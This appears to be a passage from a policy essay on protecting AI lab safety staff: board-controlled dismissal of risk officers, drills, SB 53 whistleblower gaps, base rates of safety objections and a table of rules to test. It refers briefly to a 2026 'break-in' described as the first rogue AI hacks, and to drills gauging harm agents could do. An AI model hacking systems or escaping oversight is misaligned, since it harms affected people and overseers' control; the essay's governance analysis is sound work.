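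A hearing would help because outsiders can almost never tell why someone lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues mention an earlier case, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. A committee with access to the evidence could decide such a case, and colleagues might believe its decision.

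The evidence for making risk officers independent is moderate. Ellul and Yerramilli linked an index to lower tail risk, but that index does not cover who can dismiss a risk officer. NASA's reform after Challenger is a warning against granting independence without control of funding.

Job security doesn't give anyone influence, because managers can keep a risk controller for ten years and ignore every memo. The board committee should therefore see each objection that managers overrule, and should publish the number of overruled objections once a year.

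Boards can also be weak. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but pressure from investors and staff brought him back within days. A committee that protects an unpopular safety chief could face the same pressure, so a legal requirement would hold up better than a company's own rule.

### Drills and people who remember

Drills give people a recent failure to think about when there has been no real one. That should slow the fall in perceived danger, which is the first step in the claim. A lab might spend two days each quarter on a simulated break-in, with senior leaders taking part. The Navy's reactor programme similarly held seminars on the Challenger disaster, though the programme's good record is only weak evidence that such training works.

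Another option is to hire people who have lived through a disaster, but that experience can make people more willing to take risks. *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, 2017) found this among 1,508 chief executives of large American companies. It measured their exposure by deaths from floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters in each executive's birth county between the ages of 5 and 15.

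Compared with companies whose executives came from counties with no deaths, those run by executives from counties with a moderate number of deaths had 3.4% more debt relative to their size, held less cash and were more likely to go bankrupt. Companies run by executives from the worst-hit counties had 3.7% less debt relative to their size. The researchers assumed that the executives had grown up where they were born. The effects disappeared when the researchers assigned birth counties at random as a check.

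A childhood flood is very different from a failure at work, and no one should choose a safety chief by birthplace. But the pattern resembles the near-miss experiments, in which people who had escaped harm took more risk. The Hugging Face break-in did little lasting damage, so some of the people who worked through it may have concluded that such incidents are survivable. A lab hiring them should ask what they think would have happened with less luck.

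If the response team wins every drill, staff also become more confident, as they do after a mild disaster. Some drills should end in failure, followed by a discussion of how much harm the agents could have done. Drills take staff time, and there is some risk that people will mistake a real alarm for an exercise.

### What the law protects in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law written for AI company employees who report dangers. According to the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a catastrophic danger. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with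 directors every quarter.

Once the employee shows in court that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge considering a temporary order must also weigh whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence.

These rights have large gaps, many of which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes:

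- They cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean most people who work on safety or only a few, and a court may have to decide.
- A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could reach the threshold in California's disclosure rule, such as over $1 billion of damage.
- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although labs use both to test models.
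- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee can also sue for damages.

Contractors lost their whistleblower protection while California's AI bill was going through the legislature, according to the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

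SB 53's list of people an employee may tell doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI dismissed them for contacts with outside organisations, which the law therefore probably didn't protect. This matters because labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

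Protection is broader for reports of lawbreaking, because California's general whistleblower statute covers all employees. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An engineer with no safety duties could report this to the state if they had good reason to believe it.

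A lawsuit may widen that protection. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. If the courts agree that this was illegal, an employee who reports similar testing would have a good case for protection, however few people the testing endangered.

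California may also change SB 53 itself. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, thinks the law should have covered the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it.

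No general US federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators have proposed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nothing illegal had happened and the danger was far below California's threshold. In June 2026 two of the senators proposed a version that also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August.

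Better laws would make it harder to drive out people who speak up, but they would do less to protect someone who never makes a report and stops getting invited to meetings.

### When cautious people are wrong

If a lab can't easily remove its safety staff, some may block releases out of habit or to increase their own importance. Cautious staff can also be bad at the job, like the risk-averse Indian loan officers who approved more loans that later failed.

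Even excellent safety staff will usually be wrong when they object, because dangerous releases are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 releases and major tests are dangerous. A very good reviewer would object to 18 of those, but also to 196 (20%) of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 214 objections, or 8%, would be correct. A manager who sees this record in a quiet year could honestly conclude that the reviewer is a nuisance.

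If each of those objections causes a short delay that lets the lab fix any real problem, they are still worth having when the average dangerous release would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a delay (214/18). A serious incident would easily exceed that threshold, but a chatbot that is occasionally rude may not.

This is a reason to protect people's jobs and their right to object, but not to give them a permanent veto. A safety lead could be allowed to stop a release for two weeks, with board approval needed for any extension. The lab should score safety staff's forecasts like everyone else's, and include harmless cases in drills to see who raises false alarms. It must also still be able to dismiss people for incompetence, dishonesty or leaking secrets.

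Caution doesn't always reduce output. As the Argentine officers' ratings became more honest, their bank lent about 41% more to these companies relative to other banks, probably because it could tell good borrowers from bad ones. Similarly, a lab that trusted its own risk reports might release its safer models sooner.

### Which rules to try first

The table ranks the rules from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

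| Rule | Best evidence | How a lab could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate responsibility for risk files | Honest ratings by loan officers before a likely handover | Rotate half the files at random and compare how many problems people report |
| Don't pay for release dates | Worse loans within a year of a switch to commission | Remove the bonus from some teams first and compare skipped checks |
| Let only the board dismiss risk controllers | Lower tail risk at banks that strengthened risk management, and NASA's failures | Compare departures and overruled objections across labs with and without the rule |
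| Promote on the decision and the risk taken | Experiments in which a lucky outcome hid a bad decision | Have two panels rate the same files, one of which knows the outcomes |
| Run drills and hire people who have seen failures | Careful organisations with good records, but executives whom mild disasters made bolder | Measure response times and risk estimates before a drill and six months after |
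| Defer pay and claw it back | Workable bank rules, but an experiment in which delay weakened good incentives | Vary the length of deferral among new hires and compare audit results |
| Strengthen whistleblower law | Known cases of people who feared speaking, but no measured effect on who stays | Compare reports and departures before and after a change in the law |

The first test would be practical even at a single lab. Suppose an outside assessor plants minor flaws in models, and the people responsible report 40% of those they find when they expect to keep the file and 60% when they expect to lose it. The lab would need about 95 discovered flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If staff found 16 a month across both groups, the lab would have an answer within a year, without waiting for a serious incident.
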